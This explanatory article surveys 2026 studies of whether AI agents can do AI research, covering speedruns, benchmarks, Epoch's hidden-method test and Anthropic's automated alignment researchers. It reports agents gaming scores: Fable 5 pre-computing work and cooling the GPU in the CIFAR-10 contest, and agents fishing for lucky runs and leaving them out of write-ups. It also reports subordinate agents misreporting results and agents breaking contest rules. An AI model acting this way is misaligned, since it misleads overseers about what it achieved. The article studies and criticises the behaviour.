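METR reserves "breakthrough" for new research that others adopt widely, and it gives the label to Muon, an optimizer. An optimizer updates a model's parameters using the gradient, which indicates how to change each one to reduce the error. Most of a Transformer's parameters are in large matrices. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rescales each number in a matrix separately, while Muon works on the matrix as a whole.

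Muon first averages recent gradients into one matrix, *G*. Any matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength (called a singular value). If a few directions are much stronger than the rest, an update proportional to *G* mostly follows those few. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weak directions. In symbols, it replaces *G* = *USV*ᵀ with approximately *UV*ᵀ.

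Computing this exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales *G* so that no strength exceeds 1, and then applies a formula five times that turns each strength *s* into

3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵.

It can do this for all directions at once by multiplying matrices, which GPUs do very quickly. After five rounds, a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.70 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.71, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. The results don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan and his collaborators found in experiments that this hardly matters.

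Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. All the later inventions together produced a speedup of about the same size. Muon matters mainly outside the contest, because developers have used it to train models such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

Even Muon could count as a new combination of known methods, like the Transformer. Its repeated formula goes back to a method Günther Schulz published in 1933. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested using such a method to speed up Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, and Bernstein sent Jordan the draft. Many of the remaining choices came from trial and error in another speedrun.

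METR's definition also favours older work, because wide adoption takes time. Muon, for example, dates from October 2024. An idea from early 2026, whether from a human or an AI, could hardly have been adopted widely enough by April to qualify as a breakthrough.

### Four records with an agent's name on them

Between late 2025 and early 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a human contributor. Each agent was a specialised research system rather than a general coding assistant. Hiverge improved how the GPUs share work. Locus merged two GPU operations so that the chip no longer had to write the intermediate results to memory, and Aster improved how a GPU routine reads memory. Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months.

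METR judged all four changes to be shallow or moderate in depth, and imported or adapted. On its scale, a deep change needs a novel idea or a non-obvious transfer from another field. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put the Hiverge gain at about 1.2 per cent and the Locus gain at about 0.9 per cent, and describe both changes as typical optimisation techniques that would apply to many programs.

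METR points out that the agents' four records look much like recent human ones. As a rough calculation, if a third of later records are inventions, four picked at random will include no invention about one time in five ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.2). Four records are therefore too few to tell whether agents never have original ideas or have them as rarely as people do.

### The apple-picking model

METR took the hypothesis that agents produce shallower improvements from Cunningham and Shetty, who compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach every apple, given time. An agent picks faster for the same money but reaches only a share λ of them. Let *H* and *A* be the human's and the agent's picking effort, meaning the money spent on each multiplied by the rate at which it finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

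λe^(−*H*−*A*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*H*).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the human can.

Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a human would. With made-up rates, the agent picks 25 per cent of all the apples for $1,000, and the human picks 10 per cent. They are level at a little over $5,000. At $10,000 the agent is still at its limit of 40 per cent, while the human has picked 63 per cent. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing, so one agent may be worth one human, but two agents are worth much less than two humans.

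The model also predicts that a new generation of agents will produce a burst of gains, then slow down until a better generation can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model leaves out how a human discovery can create new low apples, as Muon did by introducing new settings for others to tune.

In this model, a low apple is any idea the agent finds easy to reach. The equation doesn't assume that low apples are less original than high ones, so the claim that agents can reach only shallow ideas needs separate evidence.

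### Seven hundred experiments on nanochat

Coding agents were little help to Karpathy when he wrote nanochat in autumn 2025, but in March 2026 he had one improve nanochat's training without supervision, in a set-up he called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent worked on 630 lines of Python and ran about 700 experiments in two days. It kept about 20 changes. When Karpathy applied them to a model with twice as many layers, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 per cent (gu-log, *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?*, 2026).

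The gain came from tuning. Cunningham and Shetty list changes to AdamW's constants, a multiplier in the attention calculation and even a different random seed. Karpathy said the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", but that the improvements were real and he had missed them when tuning by hand. He also found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that laboratories have used for years. He answered that those systems were far weaker, because his agent could write any code it liked, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. The methods do differ, but the difference is less visible in the results, since an older search program could probably have found many of these settings if someone had specified which ones to vary.

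### Agents in the optimizer contest

The speedrun has a separate track in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes the company's two-week test of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on this track. The agents did about 10,000 runs. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

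The agents reached their results by combining and tuning methods that people had published. They could read other contestants' submissions, and the winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had posted. Opus 4.7 found Contra-Muon only because the researchers restarted it after it had stopped working, and it then looked at the public submissions again.

In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This is the most direct evidence here that agents struggle to invent methods, because they could not simply import existing ones, which is easier. The evidence is still limited because no humans competed under the same restriction. Even Muon, which draws on Shampoo and Schulz, might have had trouble passing a strict check.

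Prime Intellect repeated the exercise in August on a larger scale, with 153 runs and 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry, still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 8 per cent. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. The newest models' training data may also have included some of the contest's methods.

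GPT-5.5 took part in both tests and needed almost 300 more steps in August, when it could not look up what people had done. Its best August run lasted only about a day, so the lack of internet access doesn't explain all of the difference.

The models had similar ideas but differed in how well they experimented. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. Interpreting ambiguous results is part of research judgement, and here it improved a lot from one model to the next, while original ideas did not increase comparably.

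Such scores depend a lot on luck. Two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs. Luck could explain many of the smaller gaps in the ranking, but the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is much too large for that.

### A borrowed idea in the CIFAR-10 contest

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small labelled photographs. The goal of its speedrun is to train a network on one A100 GPU, as quickly as possible, to classify 94 per cent of the test images correctly. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, an improvement of 7.6 per cent.

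Fable 5's main idea was to train on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, and use the full 32 by 32 only at the end. The early steps need much less compute with smaller images, although the network needs slightly more steps overall. This technique, progressive resizing, is standard in contests on the larger ImageNet collection, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it, so Fable 5 had found a new combination of known methods. Four of its five runs found some version of the idea, so it was probably not a fluke.

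Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. When they started from an older record, they gained mostly by shortening the training schedule. Opus 4.8 listed progressive resizing as a possible improvement but never tried it because it mistakenly identified the technique as part of an existing recipe. This failure to follow up on an idea fits the pattern in the optimizer contest.

Fable 5 also exploited the scoring. It did part of the work before timing started, and left the GPU idle for a minute before each timed run so that it would be cooler and run faster. Its improvement was 22 per cent by the contest's timing, almost three times the improvement that remained after an audit. When agents compete for a score, a person needs to check how they achieved it.

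### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's ability at such problems in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. In the apple example, the horizon is a little over $5,000.

METR estimated that NanoGPT contestants need about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two of the most active contestants and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. METR then had six models work on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run on the model and its experiments. Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains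 turned out to be noise when METR ran the code again.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the estimate of what people need to spend. If people need only $1,000 for each 1 per cent gain, the horizons fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order. If people need $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400. It is much more certain that newer models make real gains where older ones made none. The gains were small, about 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 1 per cent for GPT-5.5, but neither model is now among the strongest.

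METR also asked the maintainer of the speedrun to review the changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by measuring where the time went. The rejected changes included one that stopped updating part of the network when the loss was very close to the target of 3.28. This helped to reach that exact target but would be of little use to anyone with a different goal.

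### Contamination, hidden costs and scale

METR saw one kind of contamination when it started agents from a November 2024 record. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named a later one. Starting from a newer record solved this, because no model could name any later record. Indirect contamination remains, because the models have read the literature on optimizers and attention. The contestants have read it too, and one of them read nearly every relevant paper on batch sizes before setting a record with a new batch-size schedule.

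Leaderboards also leave out failures. The teams behind the four agent records did not disclose how many attempts failed or how much computing they used. Failure is normal for people too. The contestant who invented Paired Head Attention, a new way of computing attention, tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only that one worked. Karpathy's agent kept about one change in 35, a similar rate, though the changes it kept were mostly to settings. The amount of computing differs more. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, whereas Prime Intellect's first test used about 14,000 GPU-hours.

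It is hard to say how much credit people deserve. All four agent records list a human contributor, and nobody has published how closely that person directed the work. In its May test, Prime Intellect stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or fixating on one method. The August runs needed less attention because the agents got a fixed set of instructions and an automatic prompt when they were stuck. People had still chosen the problem, written the scoring program and closed the loopholes that earlier agents had exploited.

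Finally, a trick that speeds up training for a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Jordan concedes that some speedrun methods are unlikely to scale, but an early version of the recipe trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-2's level on one standard test for $233 instead of $576. Muon has been used to train much larger models. Tuned settings are less likely to carry over, because the best values often change with model size, and each trial on a large model takes far more than a few minutes of computing. Karpathy expects the leading labs to have groups of agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. How much that saves them will depend on how often results from small models hold for large ones.

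## Can agents match methods that human researchers invented?

Prime Intellect's round for novel ideas had no human contestants to show how hard the task was. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using research problems that people have already solved. The researchers hide the human solution from an agent and measure how much of that solution's improvement the agent can achieve on its own. In the tests that followed this design most closely, agents usually achieved little or none of the improvement. Anthropic reports far better results from agents that work on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), but it compared them with people in a different way.

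### The share of the human gain

The design starts from a paper whose code is public. Researchers delete the new method from the code but keep the data, the scoring program and the baselines, which are the older methods that the new one was meant to beat. An agent gets the remaining code and data, a description of the goal, and a limited amount of time and computing. If the paper was not in its training data, the agent has to find a new method or at least a new combination of known methods.

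The natural measure of success is the share of the human gain that the agent recovers:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (human score − baseline score).

Suppose the best baseline classifies 70 per cent of images correctly, the hidden method 80 per cent, and the agent's method 72 per cent. The agent has recovered 2 of the 10 points, a share of 0.2. A share of 0 means no progress beyond the baseline, and a share above 1 means that the agent's method did better than the hidden one.

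The share of the human gain that the agent achieved is much more informative than the agent's score divided by the human score. That ratio is 72/80, or 0.9, which looks close to success, but an agent that submitted the baseline unchanged would get 70/80, or about 0.88. The share does become unstable when the human gain is small. If people gained one point and identical training runs differ by half a point, luck alone can move the share by 0.5.

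The comparison also sets a fairly high bar for the agents. Such a test includes only papers whose methods worked, so it leaves out the teams that tried for months and found nothing. Many competent researchers would presumably score 0 too if they had to work on someone else's problem with an agent's budget. A low share therefore shows that an agent falls short of a successful research team, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent compares with an average one.

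### ResearchGym: one success in 15 runs

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built five tasks of this kind from papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. They used GPT-5 to extract facts such as how much GPU memory each paper's experiments needed, narrowed 1,387 candidates to 90, and chose the final five by hand. The hidden methods included a better way to split materials science texts into tokens and a way for an image classifier to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The researchers put each hidden method back into its project and reproduced the published scores with small deviations.

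An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It had one GPU, at most 24 hours, and typically $10 to $20 to spend on the model. It failed to beat the baselines in 14 of the 15 runs. In the other run, where the task was to explain what drives a model's predictions about time series, it beat the baselines by 11.5 per cent and also beat the paper's own method.

With so few runs, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 30 per cent. One success does show that GPT-5 was capable of a good result, so Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a gap between capability and reliability. They saw a similar gap in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2.

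Most of the reported failures were in running experiments. The agent was impatient, managed its time badly, relied on weak hypotheses and lost track of parallel experiments. It also hit the limit on how much text the model can process at once. Progress stopped after about nine hours. On average, the agent produced valid results for only 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks, most of which involve applying the same method to another dataset or setting. These runs are weak evidence about whether GPT-5 could think of the hidden methods, because an agent that can't finish its experiments can't test its ideas properly.

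ResearchGym reports the ratio of the agent's score to the human score, so its averages can't be compared with figures that give the agent's gain as a share of the human gain. Its papers were probably published after the training cut-offs of the models then in wide use, so testing later models will require newer papers.

### MLS-Bench: a better method or just better tuning?

An agent can raise a score without any new method, for example by training for longer or using a larger network. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and weather forecasting. In each task, the agent has to improve one component of a system, such as the optimizer or the loss function.

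MLS-Bench doesn't hide the human methods. The agent sees the code of at least three of them, including the strongest that the researchers could reproduce, and has to do better. This guards against contamination in a different way, since an agent that merely remembers a published method will at best draw level with it. Several further rules are meant to ensure that a higher score comes from a better method:

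- The agent can edit only the component under study. The length of training and the batch size stay fixed, but settings that belong to the method, such as an optimizer's learning-rate schedule, remain open.
- Where the agent can change the model itself, a program counts the parameters and rejects any model over a limit.
- Each method has to work in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes.
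- If the original experiment was too expensive, the researchers shrank it, but only as long as the existing methods kept their published ranking.

The last rule sensibly addresses the problem that methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. But it provides indirect evidence, because a scaled-down test that ranks old methods correctly may still misjudge a new one.

The scoring gives 0 to the weakest human method and 0.5 to the strongest. Let *z* be the share of the human gain, with the weakest method as the baseline and the strongest as the human score. For measurements with no natural maximum, the score is

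(3^*z* − 1) / (3^*z* + 1).

Matching the strongest human method (*z* = 1) gives a score of 2/4, or 0.5. Beating the weakest by twice as much as the strongest does (*z* = 2) gives 8/10, or 0.8. The benchmark then combines the scores from each setting with a geometric mean, so a method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.4 overall, compared with 0.57 under an ordinary average. This puts it below the best human method's 0.5, even though it did better in two of the three settings.

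Lyu and colleagues ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on all 140 tasks, and ten more models on a subset of 30. They conclude that the agents were far from reliably beating the human methods, even when given the code for those methods. The agents were better at tuning methods than at inventing them, as in the speedruns. Experts who assessed the submissions found few new mechanisms, and the agents often gave weak reasons for the ones they proposed.

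The rules may be slightly unfair to radical ideas. MLS-Bench makes the editable part of each program just large enough to hold every established strong method, so a method unlike any of these might not fit. The Transformer, for example, would have been hard to submit because it replaced a whole design. MLS-Bench is therefore best at detecting inventions that improve one part of an existing system. Most published methods are inventions of this kind, and the agents had trouble even with those.

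### Epoch AI's test of a hidden training method

Budgets in both benchmarks were small by the standards of AI research. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, at least 125 times as much as a ResearchGym run (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one, without internet access.

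The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to imitate another, whereas in SDPO a model acts as its own teacher and learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent's model had seen the paper.

Sol did better, achieving 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, so part of the apparent gain came from extra computing time. When Owen and Bye compared methods after similar amounts of time and counted only gains from legitimate changes, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

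Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Chance alone makes the best result look like an improvement. If the scores of ten identical runs follow a bell curve, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The agents' notes show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

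The write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that did very little, and barely credited the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. So a person has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Before Epoch finished its report, newer models came out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. They could no longer test whether an agent can invent the method, but they showed what happens when an agent already has the idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method, though it had searched the project's code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents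 matched the published result.

So a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. The agents also had trouble turning a known idea into a working method, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often chose the right algorithm in PyLang but failed to write it correctly. But reproducing a paper from its text is known to be hard for people too, and Epoch had no human team try it with the same budget. The test also covered only one hidden method and two models that had not seen it. Epoch calls these early results and plans to repeat the test with other papers.

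### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 study seems to point the other way. It examined how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available, the researchers instead had a weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters), teach a stronger one, Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion).

The models had to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a piece of code was correct. The weak teacher first learns the task and labels new examples, with many mistakes. The student then trains on those flawed labels. A good training method lets the student become better than its teacher, and the measure of this is the performance gap recovered:

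(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

A student model trained on its teacher's flawed labels scores 0 if it does only as well as the teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Nine Claude instances, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, found a method that scored 0.97. Two people had reached 0.23.

This formula looks like the share of the human gain, but a score of 1 means matching a student with perfect labels, whereas in Epoch's test it would mean matching the human method. Measured as a share of what the two people gained, the agents' result is 0.97/0.23, or about 4.2, compared with at most 0.15 in Epoch's test. Such a large difference probably comes from the human baselines as well as the agents. Two people working on an assigned problem are much easier to beat than a method good enough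 to become a test for other researchers.

Anthropic measured every method on examples that neither model had trained on, some from different datasets, so it is unlikely that the agents had just fitted the training examples. But the researchers chose the pair of models partly for convenience. The gap between them was large, and each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas and quickly learn which ones helped.

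The most important caveat is that Anthropic found no significant gain when it tried the best method on a production model. The agents may have exploited peculiarities of two small models and three datasets, so 0.97 measures success in one laboratory set-up. This doesn't show that the agents' work was worthless, since many human methods also fail on larger models.

A second study, published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues with Anthropic in August, tested much more thoroughly whether the agents' methods carry over. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They had several benchmarks from different sources for each behaviour. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, used three ways to disguise harmful requests: a meaningless-looking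 string of characters, a role for the model to play, and a rewording, so a trick that defeats only one disguise would improve only one of the scores.

Anthropic expressed each improvement as a "closed fraction" and added two controls. The first was another benchmark, which the agents never saw. The second tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, because a model could resist jailbreaks by refusing every request, which would make it useless. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on the unseen benchmark, in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

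This is stronger evidence than the April result, since a method that only exploited one benchmark should have failed some of these checks. But a 4.7-fold increase is still modest, and the largest production models are probably much further from the ones in the experiment. The human comparison is also different, because the study compared the agents' ideas with ideas from 28 researchers. That is little evidence of what those researchers could have achieved with weeks to test and revise their ideas. A method can also reduce sycophancy considerably without being new, so the ten successes are better evidence that agents can do useful research than that they can invent methods.

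Anthropic also has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation as a researcher. That is no reason to dismiss its figures, and it did report that the April method failed on a production model, a result unlikely to help sales. But METR warns that accounts of AI contributions to research lean towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. Companies can choose which of their projects to write up, whereas benchmark developers normally report results for every model they tested.

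### What separates the successes from the failures

Agents may have done better in some studies because of newer models, larger budgets, clearer scores or problems closer to published work. The studies differ in all four, so comparing them reveals little about which factors matter. Some studies, however, varied one factor while keeping the task the same.

Newer models do better on some research tasks. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent must train a small language model to score higher on a particular test. It can use any training method and any data except the test's answers. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the paper's finding that scores rose from 9.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent with Opus 4.6, about six months later. But an agent can do well on this benchmark by applying known methods competently, so the rise is little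 evidence that newer models are better at inventing methods.

The age of the models also can't explain why Anthropic's agents succeeded where Epoch's failed. The Claude models in the April study came before Fable 5, which recovered none of SDPO's gain. Tests with hidden methods are badly suited to tracking progress over time, because each new generation of models may have been trained on the paper. Astra scored higher than Sol, but memory probably accounts for most of the difference. Researchers can switch to a newer paper each time, but then they can't be sure the new problem is as hard as the old one.

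More money and computing don't seem to be enough. The best evidence comes from MLS-Bench, in which Lyu and colleagues varied the amount of search, computing and background material on the same tasks. None of these alone removed the difficulty. ResearchGym's agent stopped improving well before a 24-hour limit, and Epoch's agents had much larger budgets but ended up repeating old runs. Larger budgets may help more when agents can use them well. Fable 5, for example, kept finding improvements in the optimizer contest, where it could build on a long series of small gains.

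All these studies had an automatic score, so a score is not enough for success. It may still be necessary. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had no score and whose papers the experts rejected. Among scored tasks, success may depend on how quickly and reliably agents can tell from the score whether an idea works. Anthropic's April agents could test an idea in under two hours. In Epoch's test, random variation was large enough for a useless method to pass as an improvement. No study here has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could do so fairly easily by giving agents the same task with more or less noise in the score.

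In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues report a success that fits this pattern. Their system at Amazon post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. It scored 0.86 in a public contest, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. The closeness of the two scores is hard to interpret without the original model's score. If that was 0.50, the system recovered 97 per cent of the human gain, but if it was 0.85, the system recovered only half. The rank is more impressive, but a contest in post-training rewards good choices of data and settings at least as much as a new method.

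Of the possible explanations, distance from published work bears most directly on whether models are narrow, but these experiments test only one extreme of it. Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper, which reduced that distance to zero, and the agent still fell short. Distance therefore isn't the only obstacle, but the result doesn't show how quickly performance falls as the required idea gets further from anything in print. Measuring this would require many hidden methods, graded for originality before any agent sees them. ResearchGym has five hidden methods and Epoch has one, while MLS-Bench shows its agents the methods they have to beat.

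When agents choose their own problems, they tend to stay close to existing work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 agents that each carried out a study, mostly in AI research, under broad themes set by people. In a blind comparison, 89 per cent of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 20 per cent of the agents' studies, though the agents scored higher for rigour and clarity. The agents may have been less original partly because nobody required them to be. But when Epoch did require originality, the result was a small gain from borrowed methods.

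The contrast between Epoch's and Anthropic's results may also depend on how much of the possible improvement people had already found. This fifth explanation fits at least as well as the other four. In Anthropic's April study, two people had left 77 per cent of the gap open, so even a fairly ordinary idea might have beaten them. Epoch measured its agents against the full gain of a successful new method. A direct test would give several human teams the SDPO problem, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no access to the paper. If most of them also recovered about 15 per cent of the gain, the agents' result would look quite respectable.

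## Can agents do research when no score tells them they are right?

Agents can do most of the practical work of a research project without a score, including reading the literature and running experiments. In the most direct test, they were much worse at deciding what their results meant and what to try next. That test covered only two projects, and the models it used are no longer the strongest.

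### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers take the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, have an agent try to answer it, and ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the answer or looked it up, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

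Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters directly. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become unreliable. The authors wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough.

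Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and start subordinate agents. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for GPUs, web access, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. It could check its remaining time and money at any time. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subordinate agent that received only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

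The original authors gave these scores:

| | Personality traits | Detector for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". In both reviews, originality scored at least as high as every other criterion, which suggests that a lack of new ideas was not the agents' main weakness. The reviewer of the paper on personality traits thought its approach was new but called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre".

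### An alarm that should ring only for harmful changes

The detector project shows how such a paper can go wrong. It concerned TabPFN, a Transformer that makes predictions from tables. For example, a hospital could give it the records of past patients, including who fell ill, and those of new patients. TabPFN then predicts in one pass, without further training, which new patients will fall ill. If the new patients come from a different population than the past ones, the predictions may get worse without warning, and the hospital may not learn the true outcomes for months.

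The agent had to design an alarm for this situation that would go off only when accuracy fell. Many existing methods check only whether the new data look different from the old, so they would also go off if the hospital switched from recording weights in kilograms to pounds. The new alarm also had to use something specific to TabPFN and similar models, such as the calculations that connect new rows to the labelled examples, so that it would work less well on other kinds of model.

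The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, testing them mostly on data it had altered. More than 100 hours of the original five days remained, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it decided to write a paper arguing that TabPFN's internal signals are no use for this purpose.

Part of the resulting paper argued that no alarm can detect a change in how patients' records relate to their outcomes if the records look the same as before. This is true, but it hardly needs experiments, because nobody knows the new outcomes yet and so the alarm receives the same information whether or not the relation has changed.

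The paper also concluded that TabPFN's internal signals have no advantage over general methods. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, agreed from his own experience that the few signals it tried don't work, but he called the broader conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

Finally, the agent proposed a general test based only on the model's predictions, which beat two established detectors on artificial changes. On real changes its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a test scores a harmful change higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nguyen thought the test mostly repeated published work. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival detector whose code was public.

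Over ten rounds of review and revision, the agent's AI reviewers kept returning a "weak reject". Its final self-review identified the central flaw, that the failure of six statistics could not rule out a seventh that worked. The agent responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations, but the result was still not useful. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to decline, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result, but it had days left when it chose to do so.

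### Time and money left over

The agent working on personality traits had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours because the first method gave some positive results. Much later, it tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. It used the extra day for a nine-hour experiment with a new method, which also failed.

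This agent spent just over a third of its $3,000, and the detector agent spent about 40 per cent. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that learning from human work gives models a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour. This is plausible, though their experiment doesn't test it.

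The agents also lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its single credit for the best outside reviewing tool. In their final reports, both agents cited the most lenient tool's recommendation to accept early drafts, although the other reviews were much harsher.

These agents reported their work better than the agents Owen and Bye tested. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Having no score to raise may have helped. The agents could still have tried to please their AI reviewers, but they gave up attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

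### How much the two rejections show

The reviewers may have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. They were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and published the reviews, along with the logs of the project whose original paper is now public. Bias is unlikely to explain all of the reviewers' criticisms, because some of the faults are easy to check. For instance, the paper on personality traits had no charts in its main text, compared with 15 figures in the original.

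A larger gap is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took much longer and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This reply answers the objection about money fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of how a person would have done in the same time.

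A bug in OpenClaw may have made the results worse. It forced 14 restarts in the detector project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug mattered, since both runs failed in similar ways. The run with more restarts did get the lower score, but two runs on different questions aren't enough to tell whether the restarts were the reason.

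Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, quotes a related criticism from Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier automated research system. Lu thought the agents had too few guardrails and that more restrictive software would easily solve some of their problems. He is probably right about page limits and unspent money, since a program can enforce rules on both. It is less clear what rule would have led the detector agent to a better idea.

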